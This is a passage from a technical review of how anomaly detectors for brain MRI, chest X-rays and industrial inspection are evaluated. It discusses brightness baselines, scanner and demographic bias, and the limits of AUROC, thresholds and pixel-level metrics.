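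These results also benefit from steps outside the model. Behrendt and colleagues shrank the brain mask, smoothed the residual, and used scans with known lesions to choose the threshold. Even so, the best model's overlap with multiple sclerosis lesions was only about 10%.

The amount of noise is a compromise. With too little, the anomaly survives in the reconstruction, and with too much, normal anatomy is lost as well. For tumours, patched diffusion worked best at noise level 400 out of 1,000. Liang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for compression and try to avoid it by hiding only what still looks abnormal:

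1. A mask covers the whole brain, and noise replaces everything under it.
2. The model rebuilds the masked area from whatever is visible and from a filtered copy of the scan that keeps only fine detail, such as edges.
3. Pixels with a small error count as normal, and the method uncovers them.
4. The model rebuilds the rest with this additional information, and the process repeats until the mask shrinks by less than 1%.

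The filtered copy addresses the boundary problem by showing the model where tissue ends. But the copy comes from the scan being examined, so it also contains the outline of any sharp-edged lesion, which the model could use to rebuild the lesion. Conversely, normal tissue can be marked as an anomaly. An unusual fold of the cortex, for example, stays under the mask if the model never rebuilds it accurately enough.

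## What do medical anomaly detectors respond to besides disease?

A residual is largest where a scan is much brighter or darker than its reconstruction, so very bright lesions are easy to find even with a poor model of normal anatomy. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, tested using the scan's brightness as the anomaly map, without any model.

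### Brightness as a detector

Meissen and colleagues used FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid. Multiple sclerosis lesions are brighter than the surrounding tissue on these scans, and tumours usually are too. Their method needs no training. It removes the skull from the image and equalizes the histogram, which replaces each voxel's intensity with roughly the share of the brain that is darker. It then marks all voxels above a threshold and discards clusters of fewer than 20 voxels.

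The table compares its Dice overlap with that of the best learned detector in each comparison.

| Disease (dataset) | Part of the brain | Brightness | Best learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis (MSLUB) | most slices | 0.374 | 0.333 |
| Multiple sclerosis (MSSEG2015) | most slices | 0.431 | 0.342 |
| Multiple sclerosis (MSLUB) | four slices | 0.613 | 0.465 |
| White matter hyperintensities (WMH) | four slices | 0.557 | 0.441 |
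| Tumours (BraTS) | four slices | 0.738 | 0.759 |

A learned detector, a transformer trained on a large collection of healthy scans, beat brightness thresholding only on tumours. The comparison is not quite even, because the learned detectors' figures come from their own papers and the images were prepared somewhat differently. The Dice values for brightness also use whichever of 100 thresholds worked best on the test scans. But *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a benchmark that ran the methods itself, found a similar result on the 2021 edition of BraTS, where thresholding brightness had the second-best Dice, ahead of advanced diffusion models.

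Meissen and colleagues suspect that the learned detectors don't find lesions by learning normal anatomy, because the scan itself contains enough information to match their performance. The results can't prove this, since two anomaly maps can have the same Dice score for different reasons. But the results show that a good Dice score on bright lesions is no evidence that a detector has learned what a healthy brain looks like.

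Brightness alone also doesn't distinguish patients from healthy people. After equalization, a threshold of 0.95 marks the brightest 5% of every brain, except for the small clusters that the method discards. It can outline a lesion in a patient known to have one, but it would mark a similar amount of tissue in a healthy volunteer.

It also can't find diseases that don't make tissue brighter. In Alzheimer's disease, parts of the brain shrink and fluid, which is dark on FLAIR, fills the space. Some bright regions are also unrelated to disease. *Unsupervised brain lesion segmentation from MRI using a convolutional autoencoder* (2018) warns that artifacts or remnants of the skull that the software failed to remove can look like lesions on FLAIR.

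### Do newer models do more than measure brightness?

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, repeated the comparison with four newer detectors. They trained them on healthy T2 scans and tested them on T2 scans of 312 BraTS patients with brain tumours. T2 is another type of MRI, on which both fluid and most tumours are bright. Three detectors use residuals. REFLECT corrects a compressed version of the scan in a single step, while cDDPM and UCCD are diffusion models guided by a summary of the scan. The fourth, AnomalyDINO, here uses a memory bank of healthy brain patches.

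MIRTO is an evaluation protocol rather than a detector, and it has four parts:

- It checks that every anomaly map lines up with the tumour mask.
- It sets thresholds on separate validation patients and reports how much healthy tissue the detector then marks in the test patients.
- It repeats each comparison under 15,552 combinations of reasonable evaluation choices.
- It resamples the patients to estimate the uncertainty of each difference.

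A threshold chosen on one group of patients can mark a different amount of healthy tissue in another. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee chose thresholds that marked an average of at most 20 cm³ of healthy tissue per validation patient. In the test patients, the average was between 12.9 and 18.9 cm³, depending on the detector. At these thresholds, UCCD's Dice score was 0.020 higher than cDDPM's, but it was 0.001 lower when both detectors marked the same volume of healthy tissue. UCCD's advantage therefore came from how its threshold transferred to the test patients, not from a better anomaly map.

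At equal false-positive volume, all four detectors had higher Dice scores than T2 brightness. With 20 cm³ of false positives, the difference was 0.44 to 0.46 for the three residual models and 0.098 for AnomalyDINO. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the detectors only reproduce the input scan's brightness. They could still respond to a combination of brightness and position, such as bright tissue in a place that is dark in healthy brains.

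FLAIR brightness did much better, although the comparison isn't fair because the detectors were never given FLAIR scans. It beat AnomalyDINO on every metric. It also beat the three residual models in voxel AUROC (the pixel-level AUROC for three-dimensional scans) averaged across patients, leading REFLECT by 0.018. When all patients' voxels were pooled, REFLECT led by 0.071. FLAIR brightness never beat the residual models in Dice.

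Pooling patients can lower the AUROC in the same way that mixing dark and normal pictures did for industrial detectors. A tumour may score higher than the healthy tissue around it but lower than another patient's healthy tissue. A threshold low enough to detect that tumour then also marks the other patient's healthy tissue, which lowers Dice too. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee rescaled each FLAIR scan by its own mean and standard deviation. A large tumour raises both, which lowers its score.

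Whether the residual models found a tumour depended more on its size than its brightness. They found 92% to almost 100% of large tumour regions but at most 12 of 165 small ones (below 17.4 cm³, the volume of a ball 3.2 cm across). Many of the small regions are probably fragments near a larger tumour, but the result suggests the models are also unlikely to find small lesions that occur on their own. In the main analysis, contrast on T2 had a clear additional effect only for REFLECT, and a slight one for AnomalyDINO.

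The share of lesions found depends heavily on the minimum size that counts as a lesion. REFLECT found 287 of 472 tumour regions (61%), excluding regions under 50 mm³. Including those fragments raises the total to 5,473 and lowers the share to 5%, even though the detections are the same.

The evaluation choices also affected which detector had the highest Dice score. Each of the three residual models came first in 26% to 39% of the combinations, although the order in voxel AUROC was always the same. The ranking also depended on the healthy scans used for training. REFLECT trailed UCCD by 0.042 in Dice when both were trained on T2 scans from two London hospitals, but led by 0.100 when both were trained on a broader mix. The mix included T1 scans, another type of MRI, so it's unclear whether the new sources or the new scan type made the difference.

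### How much brain is in the slice

Medical studies often score whole slices of a scan and report how well the scores separate slices with a tumour from those without. This can reveal little about where a detector responds, as a mistake during the work on *MIRTO* shows. The evaluation read cDDPM's maps with the axes in the wrong order and ignored how they had been cropped. This lowered the voxel AUROC from 0.873 to 0.583, while the slice-level AUROC changed by a smaller, though not negligible, 0.112.

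A similar error with REFLECT, swapping rows and columns, is a clearer case. It lowered the voxel AUROC from 0.936 to 0.616, while the slice-level AUROC stayed at 0.915. A slice's score is the highest value in it, and the swap moves that value to the wrong place without changing it.

Errors can even improve a detector's measured performance. AnomalyDINO's slice-level AUROC rose by 0.181 when Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee deliberately flipped its anomaly maps from front to back. A flip can change a slice's score only by changing which values fall inside the brain mask, so the unflipped maps presumably had misleadingly high values near the edge of the brain.

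A slice-level score can also succeed by measuring anatomy. Tumours tend to appear in the large slices through the middle of the brain. Ranking slices only by how much brain they contain gave an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.887 to 0.907 for the three residual models.

Comparing only slices of similar size removed just part of this advantage. Brain area alone still scored 0.668 instead of the expected 0.5, because most patients have few tumour-free slices as large as those with a tumour. A second control, which worked better, replaced a patient's slice scores with those of other patients whose brains were about the same size. The patient's own scores did better than the borrowed ones by 0.23 to 0.27 for the residual models and by 0.12 for AnomalyDINO. The detectors therefore respond to something specific to each patient, but much less than a slice-level AUROC of 0.9 suggests.

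These results come from one dataset of mostly large, conspicuous tumours. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also developed the protocol on the same 312 patients and call all their tests exploratory.

### When healthy and diseased scans come from different places

Many public collections of patients' scans contain no scans of healthy people, so researchers often take those from another hospital or project. The two groups then differ in scanner, settings and population as well as in health.

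Suppose healthy people at hospital A get anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 3. The scanner at hospital B adds 3 points to every score, and the disease adds nothing. Patients from hospital B then score 4, 5 and 6, so comparing them with the healthy people from hospital A gives an AUROC of 100%. Healthy people from hospital B also score 4, 5 and 6, so comparing the patients with them gives an AUROC of 50%. If the scanner at hospital B lowered scores instead, comparing patients from hospital B with healthy people from hospital A could hide a disease that the detector does respond to.

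*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that chest X-ray classifiers are prone to learning shortcuts from their labelled training images. With a one-class detector, the merged test can give misleading results even if the detector has learned nothing about hospital B.

Comparing voxels within the same scan, as *MIRTO* does, largely avoids this problem because the same scanner imaged both the tumour and the healthy tissue. The problem is most serious when each scan gets a single score.

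Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*. They trained a variational autoencoder on scans of healthy white women from Siemens scanners, then tested it on patients with Alzheimer's disease who differed from this group in one respect at a time. Each test compared the patients with two sets of healthy people, one from the training group and one from the patients' own group.

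| Patients with Alzheimer's | Number of patients | AUROC, healthy people from training group | AUROC, healthy people from patients' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group as in training | 131 | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Philips scanner | 73 | 50.3% | 54.7% |
| GE scanner | 36 | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| Men | 188 | 86.7% | 61.7% |
| Black women | 16 | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Asian women | 8 | 65.1% | 73.6% |

The 86.7% result for men overstates how well the detector recognizes Alzheimer's disease in them, because healthy men also had higher residuals than the women in the training group. When men with the disease were compared with healthy men, the detector did slightly worse than it had on women. Differences in brain volume don't seem to explain men's higher residuals, which were present even when men and women had similar volumes.

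On Philips scans, the detector performed close to chance in both comparisons, so the choice of healthy people doesn't fully explain the scanner's effect. On GE scans, it did as well as on Siemens scans when the healthy people were scanned on the same scanners as the patients. The groups of Black and Asian patients are too small to support firm conclusions.

For men, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 89.8% to 38.4% when the comparison group changed. Much of that fall came from the drop in the share of patients, from 61% of the first test set to 28% of the second, because random scores would give an area equal to that share. Bercea and colleagues consider this area more reliable than the AUROC for unbalanced groups, but the AUROC doesn't depend on the share of patients, so its change is better evidence here.

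They also cite two earlier results in which the disease was hardly needed for good performance. In one, detectors of polyps (growths in the bowel) still performed excellently after researchers removed the polyps from the error maps. The other is the earlier test of chest X-ray models on head scans and other unfamiliar images, and they now attribute its near-perfect separation to background pixels alone. Backgrounds can reveal an image's source because hospitals and software differ in the field of view they record and how much black padding they add around the body.

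On chest X-rays, MorphAEus produced some of its highest residuals on text and implanted devices. If patients with a disease have tubes or pacemakers more often than healthy people, these objects alone will raise the AUROC, even when all the images come from one hospital.

Some researchers keep the scanner constant by drawing the healthy group from the patients' own scans, using slices without visible lesions. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, object that these slices still come from diseased brains. In patients with tumours, they also tend to contain less brain than the slices with a lesion, so a detector can again appear to find lesions when its scores reflect brain area.

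It is hard to say how common these errors are outside brain imaging. Two benchmarks, BMAD and *MedIAnomaly*, cover many kinds of medical image. According to Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, BMAD compares 15 algorithms on six datasets, and *MedIAnomaly* compares 30 on seven. But *MedIAnomaly* acknowledges that few of its images have detailed annotations, and that the images that have them mostly show prominent brain tumours. Without detailed annotations, a benchmark can measure whether diseased images score higher, but not whether the disease causes the higher scores.

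### Scanners, age and sex in a large benchmark

Frotscher and colleagues ran the largest comparison of anomaly detectors on brain scans so far. They trained the detectors on almost 3,000 T1 and 3,000 T2 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. They tested them on tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and white matter hyperintensities, and set thresholds on 92 separate scans. Average Dice ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65 across detectors and diseases, and no detector was best at everything.

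The same threshold produced very different numbers of false positives in three groups of healthy people. Most detectors did worst on scans from older 1.5-tesla machines. These scans were rare in the training data and had lower image quality. The detectors did best on a group whose scans resembled the training data. The groups also differed in who was scanned, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the scanner from those of the people.

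Frotscher and colleagues compared stroke patients whose scanners appeared in the training data with those whose scanners didn't, within four groups of patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue. For large strokes, most reconstruction methods had significantly lower Dice scores on unseen scanners. Most methods that compare learned features, including PatchCore, were barely affected, but they were worse at finding small lesions.

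The gap between scanners was narrower for smaller strokes, so Frotscher and colleagues conclude that lesion size matters more than the scanner. But Dice was already low for small strokes and had little room to fall. Patients scanned at different hospitals may also differ in ways other than the amount of damage, such as the time since the stroke.

The analysis of age and sex used healthy volunteers from a project on ageing, all listed under a single scanner, so scanner differences are unlikely to explain the results. Every detector marked more healthy tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. Some of the marks in older people may be correct, since white matter hyperintensities are common at that age and nobody had annotated them in these scans. That explanation works less well for the difference between men and women. The detectors that found lesions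 best also tended to show the smallest differences between groups.

Most detectors had nearly the same Dice and false-positive rate when trained on 92 scans as when trained on almost 3,000 of the same kind. However, Frotscher and colleagues measured the false positives on the group that resembled the training data, so the test doesn't show whether adding training scans from other scanners would help with unfamiliar scans.

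### Who gets the false alarms

Changing who is in the training data does affect a detector's performance. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) used three large collections of chest X-rays and varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of images constant. They did the same for age and race. Healthy and diseased images in each test came from the same collection, and the researchers excluded images with support devices such as pacemakers, so neither differences in source nor these devices can explain the results.

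A detector that raises all women's scores equally causes more false alarms, but an ordinary AUROC computed only for women stays the same. A new measure, subgroup AUROC, can reveal this problem. It is the probability that a random diseased person from the whole population scores higher than a random healthy person from the group, so it falls when the group's healthy members score too high.

Subgroup AUROC rose almost linearly with a group's share of the training data. Switching from an all-female training set to an all-male one raised subgroup AUROC by about 0.05 for men and lowered it by about 0.09 for women. The relationship was similar for age but weaker for race, especially for white patients.

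When the training data from one collection included equal numbers of men and women, the subgroup AUROC was still 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The gap in that collection was smallest when the training data included only women. In the other two collections, performance was equal only when women made up 70% or 80% of the training data. For race, the main detector showed no significant difference between Black and white patients when trained on balanced data.

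Older women were worst off when the training data reflected a Boston hospital's mix of patients, because disadvantages by age and sex compounded. The gap between men and women was 0.085 among older patients and 0.042 among younger ones.

Healthy women's chest X-rays got higher anomaly scores than healthy men's, but on brain scans healthy men's scores were higher. So neither sex is harder to model in general, and the direction of the difference has to be measured for each type of image. Meissen and colleagues don't know what caused the difference they found. They suggest that some groups' normal anatomy may be harder to learn, or that the diagnostic labels, which software extracted from radiology reports, may contain more errors for some groups.

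Their measure also counts only one kind of error. A group whose scores are all too high gets more false alarms, but fewer of its diseased members are missed. Which error is worse depends on what happens after an alarm. Setting a separate threshold for each group could reduce the difference, but it requires knowing each patient's group. Grouping patients by several characteristics requires more thresholds and leaves fewer patients for setting each one.

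## How can a high AUROC hide a score driven by artifacts?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so on the chest X-rays, an ordinary AUROC for women alone would not have shown that healthy women's scores were too high. AUROC also does not show what else differed between the good and the defective images, or which part of each image the score came from. Any of these limitations can hide the fact that a score comes from an artifact.

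### An artifact that accompanies the defect

Suppose a test set has 100 defective and 100 good images. A dark border appears in 90% of the defective images and 10% of the good ones. A detector gives every image with the border a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0, so its score depends only on the border and not on the product. If we pair each defective image with each good one, only the defective image has the border in 81% of the pairs, and the detector ranks those pairs correctly. In another 18%, the two images tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

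If the artifact appears in a share p of the defective images and a share q of the good ones, the AUROC of a score that reads only the artifact is

AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

With the border in half of each group, it is 0.50, although the detector is exactly the same.

Something close to this happened in tests of whether detectors trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can recognize other kinds of image. *CSI* (2020) reports that two popular sets of test images, made from the LSUN and ImageNet collections, contained noise from faulty resizing. To find out how much the noise gave away, its researchers used a score that measures only how smooth an image is:

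s(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

The total variation score, TV(x), is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. It reached an AUROC of 95.7% on the LSUN images and 90.5% on the ImageNet images, but 44.1% and 52.8% on new versions made with correct resizing.

The new versions also contained different pictures, so the resizing may not explain the whole drop. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) made a cleaner comparison by varying only the method of shrinking the LSUN pictures. Existing detectors had unusually low false-positive rates with nearest-neighbour resizing, which should leave the most artifacts.

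A crude score can do well even when there is no artifact. The smoothness score also reached 85.9% on pictures of house numbers, probably because they really are smoother than most photographs. A crude score's good result shows only that a detector could have succeeded by using the same property, not that a particular detector did.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a benchmark with an obvious shortcut: the real photographs were JPEG files and the AI-generated pictures were PNG files. Correcting for this changed the overall AUROC of four detectors by at most 0.01. But the uncorrected benchmark made one detector seem to improve under heavy JPEG compression, because the real photographs had already been compressed and lost less than the generated ones.

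If someone has recorded which images have the artifact, they can recompute AUROC using only pairs of defective and good images that both have it or both lack it. In the border example, that leaves 90 × 10 pairs with the border and 10 × 90 without it, or 1,800 of the original 10,000. The border-only detector ties on all of them, so its AUROC drops to 50%. The check needs no new images, but it discards 82% of the pairs, which makes the estimate noisier. If every defective image had the border and no good one did, no pairs would be left.

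An artifact can also escape notice because every test image shares it with the training images. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, trained detectors on street scenes from German cities and tested them on similar photographs and on street scenes from a video game. Existing methods had considerably lower AUROC on the game's images, although the content that should determine the score was similar. Testing only on German photographs could not have revealed this drop. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that such detectors mistake normal images in a new style for anomalies, and anomalies in a familiar style for normal images.

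### When every score falls by the same amount

Suppose four good products score 10, 11, 12 and 13, four defective ones score 15, 16, 17 and 18, and the threshold is 14. Subtracting a constant from all eight scores doesn't change their order.

| Change to every score | Scores of defective products | Defects found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 16, 17, 18 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| −2.5 | 12.5, 13.5, 14.5, 15.5 | 2 of 4 | 100% |
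| −5 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0 of 4 | 100% |

Removing image noise can lower pixel distances in this way, as in the resizing experiment. The shift a detector can tolerate depends on the gap between the scores of good and defective products. If the defective ones had scored 25 to 28, every score could have fallen by 10 points without causing a miss, and the AUROC would still have been 100%. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) criticizes AUROC for this reason. It also criticizes the best F1 over all thresholds, which describes a detector at only one threshold.

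Researchers need a threshold to report accuracy or F1, and they often choose it using the test labels. *The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) measured how much this helps on MVTec AD. Dinomaly's accuracy was 98% with a threshold chosen on the test set. It fell to 79% when the threshold was set from the scores of normal training images, at a level that about 2.5% of such images should exceed.

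Recall was 100%, so practically all the errors were false alarms. Given MVTec AD's overall mix of good and defective images, that would mean Dinomaly rejected about three quarters of the good products. Cools and colleagues found that Dinomaly and PatchCore both give their training images lower scores than new normal images. PatchCore does this because its memory bank consists of patches from the training images. A usable threshold has to be set with images of good products that the detector hasn't stored.

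A threshold chosen with test labels also depends on which defects the test set contains. When Cools and colleagues chose the threshold for tiles without two kinds of surface damage, the detector missed 28 of 30 such defects. When they included both kinds, it found all 30. The AUROC on the full test set is the same in both cases.

Deng's threshold avoids both problems. It is the ninth-highest score among the 150 normal images set aside for choosing it, and it usually keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, whatever the distribution of the scores. If exactly 10% of all normal images reach some cut-off, an average of 15 of the 150 will reach it, and the probability that at least nine do is 96.9%. When at least nine do, the ninth-highest score is at or above the cut-off, so no more than 10% of normal images can exceed the threshold.

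Lower false-alarm rates require more images. To claim a rate of at most α with 95% confidence, an engineer needs at least m good products, where

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

This gives 29 products for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only that many products, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. MVTec AD's 209 training images of good bottles are too few to support a claim of 1%, even if the engineer used all of them to set the threshold and none for training.

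The guarantee assumes that the images are independent and that new products come from the same distribution, so it no longer holds when the camera or the lighting changes.

Even without such a change, detection can vary widely while AUROC stays steady. Deng's three splits differ in which normal images the detector stores and which set the threshold. Across these splits, the DINOv2 detector's AUROC on images from LSM-2, one of the three optical methods in *ISP-AD*, averaged 97.4% and varied by only about 0.6 points, but the share of point defects that raised an alarm ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

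### Why pixel-level AUROC doesn't settle the matter

Suppose PatchCore's highest patch score is between 3 and 5 on every good product and between 7 and 9 on every defective one. The image-level AUROC is then 100%, whether the highest-scoring patch lies on the defect or at the image border. Shuffling the 784 patch scores in each anomaly map would not change it. Similarly, swapping rows and columns left a tumour detector's slice-level AUROC unchanged. This is why Kauffmann and colleagues also compared heatmaps with defect masks for their Clever Hans score.

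Pixel-level AUROC does use the masks, but normal pixels far outnumber defective ones. *On Pixel-level Performance Assessment in Anomaly Detection* (Rafiei, Breckon and Iosifidis, 2023) reports that an average of 96.7% of pixels in MVTec AD's test images are normal, ranging from 88.3% for metal nuts to 99.75% for screws.

A map that marked every defective pixel and 1% of the normal ones would have a pixel-level AUROC of 99.5% on both metal nuts and screws. But 93% of the marked area would be defective on metal nuts and only 20% on screws, where 1% of the normal pixels covers four times the area of all the defects.

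Precision-recall curves show this difference because precision is the share of the marked area that is defective. Rafiei and colleagues compared 11 detectors on 21 products and materials. The detectors' pixel-level AUROCs clustered at high values, while measures based on precision and recall were lower and more spread out.

Medical images can show the same gap. In *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), one version of PatchCore had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.76 on thyroid scans but an average precision of 0.24. Even at the threshold with the best F1, which the researchers picked using the test masks, 78% of the area marked as anomalous lay outside the annotated regions.

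Pixel-level AUROC also gives large defects more weight. Suppose the test images contain one stain of 9,900 pixels and ten scratches of 10 pixels each. At a threshold where the detector marks the whole stain and misses every scratch, it finds 99% of the defective pixels but only one of the eleven defects. AU-PRO, the region-overlap measure from the lighting tests, gives each defect region the same weight, so the average overlap at that threshold is 9%.

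AU-PRO only partly corrects for the imbalance between normal and defective pixels, although *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) prefers it on the grounds that it neutralizes this imbalance. AU-PRO gives small defects as much weight as large ones, but it still measures false positives as a share of all normal pixels. The usual version covers thresholds that mark up to 30% of normal pixels as defective. *EfficientAD* (2023) repeats the usual reason for this limit, which is that a map that marks more is of limited use. For screws, 30% of the normal pixels is about 120 times the area of the defects.

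Heckler-Kram and colleagues point out that with such a generous limit, the leading detectors on MVTec AD often differ by less than one point in AU-PRO. A stricter limit leaves much more room for improvement. On their harder dataset, MVTec AD 2, PatchCore's AU-PRO is 19.0% at a 5% limit, according to *SPARC* (2026).

*AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024) is stricter. It considers only thresholds at which the map marks an average of 0.001% to 0.01% of the pixels in normal images, or 10 to 100 pixels in an image of one million. Each defective image gets its own score, the average share of its defective pixels that the map marks at those thresholds. One of the paper's examples shows why this strictness can matter. The best detector for pills had a pixel-level AUROC of 98.7% and an AU-PRO of 96.7%, yet its map of one good pill had higher scores than its map of a defective one.

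They also object to precision-recall curves, because these select thresholds by how many of the known defects are found. The result depends on which defects the benchmark includes, but new ones can appear in a factory. This is a good reason to set thresholds on normal images. Precision is still useful to an engineer who wants to know how much of a marked area is actually defective.

None of these measures accounts for defects that recur in the same place. Suppose the defects cover 2% of each picture and always lie somewhere in its central quarter. A fixed map that marks the central quarter of every picture covers all the defects and 23.5% of the normal pixels. Its pixel-level AUROC is 88%, and it reaches full region overlap within the 30% limit. Its precision of 8% would at least look suspicious. But if the defects always lie within the same 4% of the picture, a fixed map of that area has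 an AUROC of 99% and a precision of 50%, which many real detectors do not reach.

### Comparing a map with another image's mask

Researchers who predict where people look in photographs ran into this problem earlier. People tend to look at the middle, so a map that marks only the middle scores well. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) includes a "shuffled" AUC, which compares where people looked in one image with where they looked in others. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) notes that this correction can favour maps that avoid the middle.

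Deng adapted the idea to defects. For each defective image, the test checks whether the image raised an alarm and whether a patch that set its score touches the defect mask. It then repeats the check with the masks of all other defective images from the same optical method. With 33 images, that makes 33 comparisons with an image's own mask and 1,056 with someone else's. The alarms, the patches and the sizes and positions of the masks all stay the same, and only the match between image and mask is lost. The test result is a difference that Deng calls lift:

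lift = rate with own mask − rate with other images' masks

A detector that always responds to the middle of the picture gets a lift of zero, however often the defects happen to be there.

Of the 378 alarms, 230 touched the image's own mask, and the table breaks down those 230. Both rates are percentages of all defective images, including those that raised no alarm. The lift is in percentage points.

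| Detector | Optical method | Own mask | Other masks | Lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | LSM-2 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 0.7 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| PatchCore | LSM-1 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 1.2 (−0.2 to 3.3) |
| PatchCore | ASM | 2.4% | 0.0% | 2.4 (0.0 to 7.0) |
| DINOv2 | LSM-2 | 68.7% | 68.0% | 0.7 (0.0 to 2.6) |
| DINOv2 | LSM-1 | 32.6% | 30.3% | 2.3 (−0.2 to 6.6) |
| DINOv2 | ASM | 38.2% | 12.3% | 25.9 (15.9 to 34.7) |
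| PaDiM | LSM-2 | 16.2% | 16.0% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.9) |
| PaDiM | LSM-1 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.3) |
| PaDiM | ASM | 0.0% | 0.6% | −0.6 (−1.5 to 0.0) |

Only DINOv2 on ASM images has an interval entirely above zero. On LSM-2, 68 of DINOv2's 70 alarms touched the defect, but this is weak evidence that the detector responds to defects, because masks from other images matched almost as often, 68.0% against 68.7%.

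DINOv2 had almost no lift on LSM-2, but that doesn't show that it ignored the defects. A mask from another image would have matched about 96% of the alarms, so the defects probably lie in nearly the same place every time. Even if all 70 alarms had touched the right mask, the lift would have been less than three points. The detector raised alarms on 70.7% of the defective images but only 6.8% of normal ones, so something about the defective images set it off. This test can't show whether that was the defect, but cropping the images so that the defects appear in different places might.

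Pooling the optical methods gives slightly stronger evidence that PatchCore's overlap with the masks is better than chance. When Deng randomly shuffled the masks within each optical method, the overlap was rarely as high as the actual overlap for PatchCore (p = 0.004) or DINOv2 (p = 0.00001), but it usually was for PaDiM (p = 0.91).

The results were much clearer on Magnetic Tile Defect, a dataset of tiles with five types of defect. Deng tested two detectors that store patches of normal tiles, one using features from the network WRN50 and the other from ViT-B/16. On 388 defective images, the WRN50 detector touched the image's own mask in 26.0% of cases and another image's mask in 5.8%, for a lift of 0.203. The ViT-B/16 detector had rates of 30.1% and 6.9%, for a lift of 0.231. The lifts were still 0.185 and 0.210 when the other masks came only from defects of the same type, which might tend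 to occur in similar places.

These two detectors had image-level AUROCs of 74.3% and 77.1%, compared with 97.4% for DINOv2 on LSM-2. So we can have strong evidence that a detector with a mediocre AUROC responds to the defect, and lack that evidence for a detector with an excellent one.

This is a preprint by a single author, and the *ISP-AD* samples have only 33 to 46 defective images per optical method. The three splits reuse the same defective images, so they add little independent evidence. The Magnetic Tile result deserves more weight because the sample is larger and Deng fixed the procedure before looking at the results. Even there, a positive lift shows only that the detector responded to something at the right spot, which could be an inspector's pen mark beside each defect.

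### What each check costs in labels

The checks differ a good deal in the labels they need.

| What AUROC can hide | Measurement | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact accompanies the defect | AUROC of a score that measures only the artifact; detector's AUROC among images that match in the artifact | Good or defective for each image, and a record of the artifact |
| Every test image shares the artifact | Scores of the same images before and after changing the artifact | None for the scores; the old labels still serve for AUROC and recall |
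| All scores shift | False-alarm rate and recall at a threshold from separate good products, before and after the change | Only good products for the threshold, with more for checking the false-alarm rate; defective ones for recall |
| The score comes from the wrong place | Overlap with the image's own mask and with other images' masks | A mask for every defective image |

A factory that has never collected a defective part can still set a threshold on good products, photograph some of them again under a different lamp or shrink the pictures with different software, and measure how far the scores move. A large change shows that the score depends on the lamp or the software.

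Masks take the most work, because someone has to outline every defect by hand. Rough outlines would probably be enough for the comparison with other images' masks, since Deng widens each mask by a full patch anyway. But the comparison needs defects in different places, however careful the outlines are.

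## Why does normal data alone not settle what counts as anomalous?

Suppose every training photograph in a factory shows a round part on a blue background. A square part on blue and a round part on grey would be equally new. A detector could score only the deviation from a round shape, only the deviation from blue, or the sum of both. All three give every training image a score of zero, so the training data can't determine which one to use, however many photographs of round parts on blue it contains.

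What counts as anomalous depends on what the engineer wants to find. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) points out that some operators may consider an unusual age anomalous while others consider age irrelevant. *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (2025) gives the example of smoking, which may be abnormal only because of a policy that the video doesn't show. A detector for quality control before radiotherapy should find image artifacts, whereas a tumour detector should ignore them.

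If nobody specifies what should count as anomalous, it depends on the detector's design. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) note in *No Free Lunch* that some methods train their features to stay the same when an image is mirrored or shifted, which makes an unusual mirror image hard to detect. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* argues that training an autoencoder on reconstruction alone doesn't determine what else it can reconstruct, and that too much capacity leads to different failures than too little. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that normalizing flows, which compute densities through a chain of invertible steps, learn local pixel correlations, and that a different architecture can bias them towards learning what the images show.

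*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no score can work against every kind of anomaly, even if it uses the exact distribution of the normal data. In one example, normal points form a round cloud centred on the origin, and the anomalies come from reflecting every point in the upper left and lower right quadrants across the horizontal axis. This empties those two quadrants but keeps each point's distance from the origin the same, so a density score has the same distribution on both clouds and its AUROC is 50%. Real defects may never look like this, and the proof shows only that someone has to specify which anomalies matter.

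### Low density depends on the unit of measurement

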